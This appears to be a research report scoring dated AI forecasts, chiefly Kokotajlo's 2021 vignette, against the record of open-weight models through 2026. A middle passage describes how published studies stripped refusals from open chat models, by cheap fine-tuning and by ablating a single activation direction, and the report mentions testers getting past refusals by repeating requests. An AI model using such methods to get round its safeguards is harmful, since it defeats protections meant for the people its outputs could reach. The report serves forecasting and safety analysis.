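# Open-weight models in dated AI scenarios, 2021 to 2025, scored against events

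## Dated AI vignettes, open-weight models and how to score them

A dated vignette is a story about the future that assigns events to particular years or months. Several researchers and forecasters published such stories about AI between 2021 and 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay with dated projections. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025).

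Over the same years, open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run, spread alongside the chatbots that companies run on their own servers. Most of the dates in the scenarios have now passed, so readers can check whether the scenarios foresaw these models and, where they didn't, whether it mattered.

### How authors write a dated vignette

Kokotajlo's method was to write a history of 2022, assume it had happened, write a history of 2023 that followed from it, and repeat for each later year. He wanted to avoid the usual habit in fiction of picking an ending and arranging events to reach it.

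He wrote the piece for a workshop run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The plan in AI Impacts' *Vignettes Workshop* was for participants to read each other's drafts and challenge the implausible parts, for instance by asking whether the US government would really do nothing at that point. The group's *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes the same process, in which writers draft a vignette, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat until the complaints subside.

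*AI 2027* used this method on a larger scale. It was written one period at a time, from the first period, up to mid-2025, through to an ending, then scrapped and written again the same way. The final version drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

A conventional forecast, by contrast, names an event, a date and a probability, or gives a number that can be checked later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of this type. One question concerned SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software problems. Respondents expected a top score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), so the forecast was clearly too high.

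Vignettes rarely resolve so cleanly, but writing one can test whether the author's beliefs are consistent. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*, by the organisers of a 2024 writing workshop, notes that an author may discover that two of their views are hard to reconcile, or that an abstract view is hard to make concrete.

### A best guess that nobody expects to come true

An author can call a story a best guess and still expect much of it to fail. If a story contains twenty claims, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all twenty come true is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The story may still be more likely than any other story with as much detail.

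In 2021 Kokotajlo claimed little more than that he knew of no alternative to his scenario that was similarly detailed and clearly more plausible. He expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. Five years later he told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, but that he still thinks the exercise is valuable.

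Scoring a forecast date also requires knowing whether it is a mode or a median. *AI 2027* took 2027 as the modal year for artificial general intelligence, meaning the single most likely year. A median is the date by which the forecaster gives even odds of arrival. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Several newspapers later compared the old mode with new medians as if they were the same measure.

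Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) that the story be read as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. On that reading, an event that arrives late is weaker evidence against the story than an event that goes in another direction.

### Open and closed models

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set by training. An **open-weight model** is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, though its maker may keep the training data and code private. Many of the scenarios use the looser term **open source** for the same thing, but in ordinary software that term means that the developer publishes the code from which the program is built. A **closed model** stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders can only send it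 requests.

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change its skills or behaviour. It costs far less than training from scratch. A **derivative model** is a modified version of an open-weight model, made and published by someone other than the original maker. **Distillation** means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. A developer can use a closed model's answers to train an open-weight model without ever seeing the closed model's weights.

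The **frontier** is the set of the most capable models in existence at a given date. The **lag** is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, monitor its users or make it refuse more requests. Once thousands of people have copies of a model's weights, the developer can do none of this reliably. A forecast whose plot relies on a company or government controlling access to AI therefore depends on how good the downloadable models are.

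### Five elements and four verdicts

A vignette can bear on openness in five ways:

- whether capable open-weight models exist at all;
- how near the frontier they are;
- who releases them, Chinese developers included;
- what outsiders do with them, such as fine-tuning them, building products on them or removing their refusals;
- what follows in politics or security.

Each element first gets a label. *Stated* means the author wrote the claim down. *Implied* means the plot could not happen unless the claim were true. For example, if a small group with little money runs its own modified chatbot, somebody must have given the group a model it could modify. The implied label needs an argument, and it does not apply if the plot would work just as well without open models. *Silent* covers everything else.

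Each stated or implied element then gets one of four verdicts based on the record up to December 2026: *right*, *wrong*, *partly right* or *not yet due*. *Partly right* means the event happened, but with a different date, size or actor than the author claimed. *Not yet due* means the author placed the event after December 2026. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) uses a similar category, listing two of eight predictions as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

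Omissions are harder to score, because no author can mention everything and a grader who penalizes every omission will end up rewarding length. An omission therefore counts against a text only if it is a *material omission*, meaning that the missing development happened within the vignette's own dates and affects a claim the author made. For example, a story might have one company deciding what the public may ask an AI, and never mention downloadable models. If good ones existed by then, the omission undermines the story's main claim, because users could have turned to those models instead. The same omission would probably not matter in a story about building chip factories.

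Scoring could also penalize the same gap several times. An author who leaves out open models will address none of the five elements, but that is one decision, so it counts as one omission.

### A worked example: chip export controls

A claim unrelated to openness shows how the scoring works. In his entry for 2024, Kokotajlo described China and the United States in a full-scale battle over chips, with export controls and tariffs. He states this explicitly, so the label is *stated*. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, as Alexander acknowledged when he listed the story's errors. Collier also credits Kokotajlo with predicting the controls but says his date was two years off. The verdict is therefore *partly right*.

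The entry first mentions the controls in 2024, and in a story told year by year, that works as a date. A chip importer who had planned around it would have prepared about two years too late. This counts against scoring the entry *right*, although one could argue for that score because the entry describes conditions in 2024 and the controls were in force that year.

*AI 2027* lists export controls among the 2021 story's successes and does not mention the timing. Alexander, one of its co-authors, lists the same prediction among the errors and gives its date as mid-2024, though Kokotajlo named only the year. Neither slip is serious, but together they are a good reason to check the original wording before judging a prediction, and to report the event and its date separately.

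### Counting a story as a list

The obvious way to grade a vignette is to split it into predictions and count how many were correct. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, does this for the entries for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly rows add up to 35 predictions, of which 19 were totally correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong. (The printed totals give 8 and 6 for the last two categories because of an adding error.) Getting more than half right is impressive for a text written before ChatGPT, though it is less clear what the fraction measures.

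Scenarios are hard to score partly because it is unclear how many predictions each one contains. One sentence about the largest models of 2023 covers their size, cost, training time and share of chip output, and could count as one prediction or four. The AI Futures Project met the same problem when it graded its own work, where 7 of its 15 numerical predictions for 2025 concerned computing power. When it averaged by category, it found that progress was at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Averaging the same results over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

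The claims also depend on one another because each year's story builds on the last, so one mistaken belief can produce several errors. Collier pointed to such a belief in the 2021 story, where Kokotajlo overestimated how fast companies could build new chip factories and how much AI would help with chip design. His claim that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 failed along with that belief. A single good insight can likewise earn credit many times.

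The AI Futures Project's preferred approach avoids some of these problems. The grader judges whether events are roughly following the predicted course and, if so, how fast, then stretches or shrinks the remaining timeline to match. This works well for benchmark scores and revenue but badly for openness, because a Chinese company's decision to publish its weights is not a quantity that can progress at 65% of the predicted speed. This report therefore gives each of the five elements its own verdict and does not combine them into an overall percentage.

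### Searching for one phrase

Keyword searches are not enough to score these texts, because they can miss mentions of open-weight models and return passages about something else. In the early 2026 part of *AI 2027*, an "open-weights model" is among the public releases that match or beat the leading company's earlier system, but a search for "open source" misses that line. A search for "download" finds Kokotajlo's 2021 entry for 2026, in which users download a new version of a game-playing companion every month. That passage may only describe an ordinary app whose model stays on a company's servers.

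Relevant assumptions can also appear outside the story. In a companion post, *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander put the best models in what he called open-source AI a year or two behind the leading companies. The post is good evidence of what one co-author had in mind, but someone who read only the story would not have seen it, so a claim made only in the post does not count as a claim made in the story.

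Even careful readers miss predictions. The LessWrong grader overlooked a claim about 2022 because it was in the entry for 2024, and found it only after also having a language model extract the predictions. Graders can avoid such omissions by reading the whole text and asking, at each turn of the plot, who must have access to which model.

### Hindsight, and what an author could see in August 2021

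Kokotajlo was right that a grader has to allow for how hard a prediction was when its author made it. The rise of open models can seem obvious in December 2026. He anticipated this sort of criticism, and challenged anyone who held his story's errors against his judgment to produce a vignette they had written in 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That asks too much, since a reader can spot a mistake without having written a rival story.

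The LessWrong grader used a five-point scale of difficulty, which runs from things already generally known, through expert consensus and speculation that follows a trend, to predictions with no trend behind them. Every claim the grader marked as plainly wrong scored at least three. Applying such a scale to claims about openness requires knowing what was public when each author wrote, which for the earliest story was August 2021.

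By then the argument over releasing weights was more than two years old. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters in its largest version, and held that version back because of worries about misuse. It released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model in November 2019. Within weeks an outside developer had fine-tuned it into AI Dungeon, a popular text adventure game. Its successor, GPT-3, came out in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and outside developers could use it only through OpenAI's servers.

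EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, formed in 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. In March 2021 it released its GPT-Neo models, the larger of which had 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-J followed in June, two months before Kokotajlo published. Anyone could download it, and it had 6 billion parameters, about one twenty-ninth as many as GPT-3.

An author writing that August needed no foresight to include downloadable models or outsiders who modify them, so those claims rate a one or a two on the five-point scale. Predicting that such models would trail the frontier by no more than a year would have taken foresight, because EleutherAI's largest model was still far smaller than a closed system already a year old.

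## What happened to open-weight models from 2021 to 2026

By December 2026, a little over five years after GPT-J, the best open-weight model came from a Chinese company and was about three months behind the best public closed models.

### Releases, from Stable Diffusion to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two open models reached the size of GPT-3 in 2022. In May, Meta offered OPT, with 175 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for it, and in July BigScience, an international research collaboration, put the slightly larger BLOOM online. Running either took a rack of expensive chips, so few people did. Many more people used Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights the start-up Stability AI released in August 2022. It produces a picture from a written description and runs on a gaming computer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads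 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that image generators of this type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% within a year.

The breakthrough for open-weight language models came from a leak. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Hobbyists were soon running LLaMA on laptops. In March a Stanford group fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 examples it had generated with an OpenAI model, producing a passable chat assistant called Alpaca for less than $600.

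Meta released Llama 2 openly in July 2023, under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. It was still weak for its time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, scored its largest version at 39.9 on a composite of four benchmarks, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The French company Mistral narrowed the gap that winter with Mixtral. According to SemiAnalysis, open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They took less time to approach OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024 and scored 95.5. DeepSeek-V3, published that December by DeepSeek, a Chinese company funded by a hedge fund, scored 94.1.

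DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it came 130 days after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1. Investors were alarmed that a cheap rival had appeared so quickly, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

In his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an American researcher who builds open models, lists nine key open-weight releases between April 2025 and August 2026. Eight came from Chinese companies, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3, and several versions of Z.ai's GLM. The ninth was gpt-oss, a pair of models released in August 2025 that were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

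Meta, which had led the field for two years, moved away from open weights. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described as the company's first AI model without open weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that open models would come later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models for laptops, in August, and published the weights of a version of Muse Spark on 15 October. But it kept its stronger new model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, citing security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). A forecast in 2024 that Meta would stop giving away its best model but would not abandon open models altogether would have been right.

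The leading open-weight models at the end of 2026 were Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights by 4 November, as promised. At launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) judged in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had ever scored so highly against the frontier. Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on 1 December (Amazon, 2026).

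Few people can run models like these at home. Meta's open version of Muse Spark has 816 billion parameters. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as the first of its class to run on a desktop, but the setup requires two linked Apple computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Chinese models are often bigger. In most months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest American one usually had fewer than 130 billion, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a Chinese news item on Hugging Face's data.

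The models people download are far smaller. Longpre and colleagues put the average downloaded model in 2025 at about 20 billion parameters and the median at 406 million. Small models are therefore the relevant comparison for someone with one gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that these models match the frontier within a year or less.

### How far behind the frontier

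On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public closed models and Ergo was 177 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026). Raschka counted back to the first day a public closed model had scored as high as each open model on a composite index. Epoch AI's general index shows a similar lag, averaging four months since January 2026, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier, according to *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026).

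Part of the disagreement comes from when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, though the model had not changed. The lag grows each day until the next open model arrives, so it is smallest when measured at release.

The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months where the test questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. Amazon's own comparisons show a similar pattern. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses and kept out of training, Kimi fell to 58.6 and Opus rose to 85.3. On a science benchmark, Kimi scored 35.7 and Opus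 61.2. Amazon has an interest in these results, since Ergo beat Kimi on the company's private tasks, but it had no obvious reason to favour Opus.

Open-weight models also seem to lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking exercises and on simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a multi-step attack by itself. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short exercises, but on the long attacks it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than exercises.

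All these measures compare open models with closed models that the public can use. As Raschka points out, laboratories also have unreleased models, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer by some unknown amount. A vignette that put open models less than a year behind the public frontier in 2026 counts as right on every measure, and one that put them three months behind counts as right on some.

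### Chinese developers take the lead

Chinese companies had the best open-weight language model before they had the most downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. DeepSeek-V3 put China ahead of the United States in December 2024 on Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. Total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in late July 2025, and the gap then widened quickly.

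| Region of developer | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about four fifths of the Chinese total and nearly twice the 476 million for Meta's Llama. This is mainly due to Qwen's small models. In February 2026, six of them had about as many downloads as everything published by six rival organizations combined.

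These numbers measure downloads, not users. Every request for a model file counts as a download, so automated software inflates the totals, especially for small models. A company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand servers counts only once. Longpre and colleagues used a stricter method, counting at most one download per user per model per day, and also included image and speech models. Among models less than a year old, they attributed 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 to Chinese models and 15.8% to American ones. Much of the rest went to models from individuals and online groups with no clear nationality. China's lead is much narrower by this count, but in both studies it overtook the United States in 2025.

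Later figures should be read with more caution. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported 3 billion downloads for Qwen over six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Qwen's figure averages about 500 million a month, whereas Lambert and Brand had counted 154 million in February. The two counts probably don't cover the same files, though Qwen may also have kept growing remarkably fast.

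Developers abroad build heavily on the Chinese models. South Korean accounts published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, and 49.3% of them were modifications of Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023. The share based on American models fell from 79.5% to 35.9% over the same period. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, repeats these figures from Korean press coverage of a Korean think tank's study. American companies also use the Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied a lot on Qwen, and the coding company Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi.

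Paid use moved in the same direction. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of its open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. By the summer, the six most popular models on the service, open or closed, were all Chinese, according to 龙's article *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* on a Chinese financial news site. Longpre and colleagues distrust OpenRouter as a guide because its customers are unusual, and companies that use only one supplier don't need it. 龙 also gives a more useful figure from the hosting company Vercel, where open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026.

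Moonshot had a practical reason to release the weights of Kimi K3. Three days after it launched the model in July 2026, demand had used up its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions. Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own chips. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that this could spread the model far beyond what Moonshot could host itself.

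American companies say that Chinese developers caught up partly by distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. DeepSeek replied in September, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained a good deal of text written by OpenAI's systems. DeepSeek's denial is more plausible because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, which left little of it to copy, though final answers were available to anyone.

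In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek was responsible for about 150,000 of them. The Stanford group had needed only 52,000 examples to turn LLaMA into an assistant, so 150,000 well-chosen ones could change how a model behaves, but the count doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from another company's model. *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that by August OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. Neither company alleged that anyone had stolen its weights, which matters for scenarios in which China catches up by theft.

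### What outsiders do with the weights

Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, over 170,000 of them derivatives of Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the platform's autumn report. Alibaba's own figure, which Zhang quoted in August, was over 300,000. Alibaba may be counting derivatives on other websites, but nobody has reconciled the two numbers. Lambert and Brand avoid part of the problem by measuring shares of new derivatives and excluding repackaged copies. By their count, Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026, when Qwen's was 69%.

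A lot of the work is repackaging. Volunteers and small companies take a large model and store each parameter with fewer digits, a process called quantization, so that the file fits on an ordinary computer with a small loss of quality. A group attached to LM Studio, an app for running models locally, had 16.4% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted for recent models, more than any other publisher, including DeepSeek. People use these copies as offline assistants that send nothing to a company's servers.

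Artists and hobbyists mostly alter image models. They usually train an adapter, a small file of extra weights added to the original model to steer it towards one style, character or face. An adapter takes minutes or hours to train on a home computer, and thousands of people began making them within months of Stable Diffusion's release. One of the most downloaded models in Longpre and colleagues' data, made by a single unaffiliated user, finds faces and hands in generated pictures so that software can redraw them.

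Companions are another large use. Early in 2023, a volunteer group fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J into Pygmalion, a chatbot that plays fictional characters, for users who disliked the filters on commercial services. Role-play remained popular. In December 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of OpenRouter's traffic and reported that role-play made up about half of all open-model use there. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, as noted above, and its data excludes people who run companions on their own machines.

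Many derivatives exist to remove refusals. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and fine-tuning can undo that training cheaply. Gade and colleagues, in *BadLlama* (2023), did this to a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters for under $200. A year later Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, removed refusals without further training. They recorded a model's internal activity, as lists of numbers, while it processed harmful and harmless requests, then subtracted one group's average from the other's to get a direction. When they edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce activity along that direction, it mostly stopped refusing. The method worked on 13 open chat models, and hobbyists soon published edited copies of most popular releases.

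Some people remove refusals for reasons other than getting harmful answers. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to discuss subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, that the original avoided or answered with the Chinese government's line.

Specialist models are harder to count because companies often keep them private. Public examples include Cursor's coding model and Meditron, which a Swiss university built by training Llama 2 further on medical papers and guidelines.

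### Misuse and government policy

The best-documented harm involves images of real people. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child abuse material online, reported finding nearly 3,000 illegal AI-made images on one dark-web forum in a month. It said offenders favoured Stable Diffusion because they could run it without supervision and fine-tune it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable adapters made to imitate identifiable people. 96% of them depicted women, many in sexual material, and users had downloaded the adapters nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Downloadable weights mattered here because a company running the same model on its own servers could have blocked the requests.

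The evidence on language models is more limited. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025 that malware it linked to Russian military intelligence had used a Qwen model to write commands for finding and copying files. But the malware used a copy hosted by Hugging Face, which could have cut off its access, so the case provides little evidence about the danger of downloaded models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers tied to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta could not take the weights back.

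Controlled tests suggest that much worse misuse had become possible by 2026. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studied the days between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Refusals gave little protection. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dangerous biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

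AISI concludes from the lag that defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to repair their systems before anyone can download a comparable model without safeguards. That interval shrank from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which people in the industry called Black October, led Lambert, a committed advocate of open models, to reconsider publicly in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Disclosures are weak evidence about attacks with open models, because defenders also find flaws, using both closed and open models.

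American policy grew friendlier to open weights over the period. In June 2023 two senators wrote to Zuckerberg to complain about the LLaMA leak. In July 2024 Biden's Commerce Department recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them. An export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 it told agencies to encourage open-source and open-weight AI, partly so that the world would build on American models.

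By 2026 the argument in the United States was largely about Chinese competition. When Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, Zuckerberg published a long essay in which he presented American open models as the answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot and urged Washington to support them (Fortune, 2026). Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Action Plan and later joined OpenAI, took the opposite view. Krywko quoted him as arguing that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

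China's government also favours open releases. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for more support for open-source AI, and Chinese companies have continued to publish their best or nearly best models. The government's tightest rules apply to chatbots offered to the public inside China, which must register and follow political limits on content. Developers abroad who download the weights are not bound by those rules and can retrain the models to remove the political limits, as Perplexity did.

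Several governments, including those of Australia, Taiwan and South Korea, barred officials from using DeepSeek's app in early 2025, mainly because it sent data to China. Such bans have little bearing on copies of the weights run locally. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organizations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this as a sign that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities from attackers. Moonshot, Meta and Amazon all put leading models online that autumn, despite whatever limits existed in China and the United States.

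Developers imposed some of the new restrictions in 2026. The licences of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the models and earn more than $20 million. GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for companies that earn more than $10 billion. Lambert, who collected these terms for his lecture, said courts have not yet tested many of them.

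## "What 2026 Looks Like" (August 2021)

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021. The story has one entry for each year from 2022 to 2026. He had planned to go further, but AI systems took over the world in his draft for 2027 and he found the takeover hard to write, so he posted only the finished years.

Open-weight models do not appear in any of the five entries. Kokotajlo doesn't mention EleutherAI, whose models anyone could already download, or the possibility of a large company publishing its weights. Early comments on the story were mostly about model sizes, economic growth and propaganda.

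The story still depends on assumptions about who can get a good model. In the 2026 entry, those assumptions help explain why the internet has split into a few hostile territories.

### Who has the models, year by year

In the scenario, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models in 2022 that are about the size of GPT-3 and learn from images as well as text. The companies fine-tune these models to answer questions or make conversation, and people pay to chat with them. In 2023 the biggest models have about half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Investors put large sums into start-ups that build apps on these models.

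In the scenario, nobody trains a much bigger model in 2024, and companies spend their money on fine-tuning and distilling instead. Russia uses language models to expand its online influence campaigns, and political campaigns use polling to train models that push readers towards a chosen opinion. Western chatbots learn to nudge users towards approved views, and China's government pursues the same methods more eagerly.

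Most of the 2025 entry concerns Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal that AIs learn to play as well as human experts. Kokotajlo also projects that training a giant model will take a tenth as much computation as in 2020 and that each unit of computation will cost a tenth as much, so a model that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 will cost ten million.

The 2026 entry contains the passage most relevant to openness. In the scenario, some degree of AI-run censorship and propaganda is normal by then on every kind of website and app. Building the neural networks for this is expensive and takes expertise, so start-ups and small businesses use Google's models and accept the censorship and propaganda that come with them.

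In Kokotajlo's one example of a group that refuses, the Mormons create a "Christian Coalition" system with its own email program, social network, payment processor and news aggregator. It has many bugs and few features. Its censorship and propaganda are years behind the state of the art because they run on smaller, older models fine-tuned on less data.

In the scenario, the internet now has four territories, which belong to the Western Left, the Western Right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay largely inside one and adopt its opinions. Chatbots from outside the Western Left's territory have different politics and are generally less advanced.

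### Five verdicts

| Element | Claim in the story | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether capable open-weight models exist | None is good enough to replace Google's | Implied | Wrong |
| How near the frontier they are | Groups that avoid the big companies are years behind | Implied | Wrong |
| Who releases them | Nothing on releases, but Chinese chatbots are less advanced and serve their own territory | Stated | Partly right |
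| What outsiders do | Small firms rent, while companies and propagandists fine-tune | Stated | Partly right |
| Politics and security | The cost of AI helps to sort people into a few large territories | Stated | Wrong |

The first two verdicts count as one mistake because both come from the same omission. Small firms in the story can either rent a model or build one. Kokotajlo leaves out the option of downloading a model that someone else has already paid to train.

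Together with that omission, Kokotajlo's explanation of why firms rent from Google implies that in 2026 nobody could download a model good enough for the job. He says the networks cost too much to create, which would not be a reason to rent if a small firm could get a good one for free. The renting alone implies nothing, since firms might rent for convenience even if good free models existed.

A firm with enough chips could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind the best public closed models. A firm with one gaming graphics card could run a smaller model that was at most a year behind. Kokotajlo was right that independent groups would mostly use smaller models, but the delay of years he predicted was far too long.

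Including downloadable models took no foresight in August 2021, since GPT-J was already available. Predicting their progress was harder, because GPT-J was so much smaller than GPT-3 that someone could reasonably have expected free models to stay years behind.

### Where the Christian Coalition gets its models

Kokotajlo might seem to deserve some credit for implying that open-weight models exist, because his Christian Coalition is short of money but runs its own fine-tuned models. Perhaps someone gave it a model to fine-tune.

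But the Coalition is short of money only compared with Google. It can afford to build a payment processor and a social network, and it could also have trained its own models. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at around $5 million, and by the story's figures an equivalent model would cost about $50,000 by 2025. The passage is equally plausible without open weights, so it does not count as a prediction of them.

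The same figure weakens the argument about renting. If an old model costs $50,000 to train, a small group that can't afford to match Google could still afford some AI of its own.

### Who does the fine-tuning

In Kokotajlo's scenario, companies, campaigns and governments fine-tune models. All three did, though propaganda grew less than he expected. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running its own uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3. Kokotajlo foresaw that Russia would use language models for propaganda, but not that the weights would come from an American company.

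Kokotajlo also left out hobbyists. In his 2026 entry, some companies try to stop their chatbots from claiming to have feelings, and users get round the restriction by rewording their questions, for example by asking about "anticipation of negative reward" when they mean pain. Real users did similar things, but from early 2023 they could also switch to a model without the restriction, such as Pygmalion, a role-play chatbot made by volunteers. He had correctly predicted that people would resent the filters. In October 2023 he added in a comment that smaller models would serve these users, but that most people would keep using the best models, which a few companies controlled.

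### Chinese and Russian chatbots

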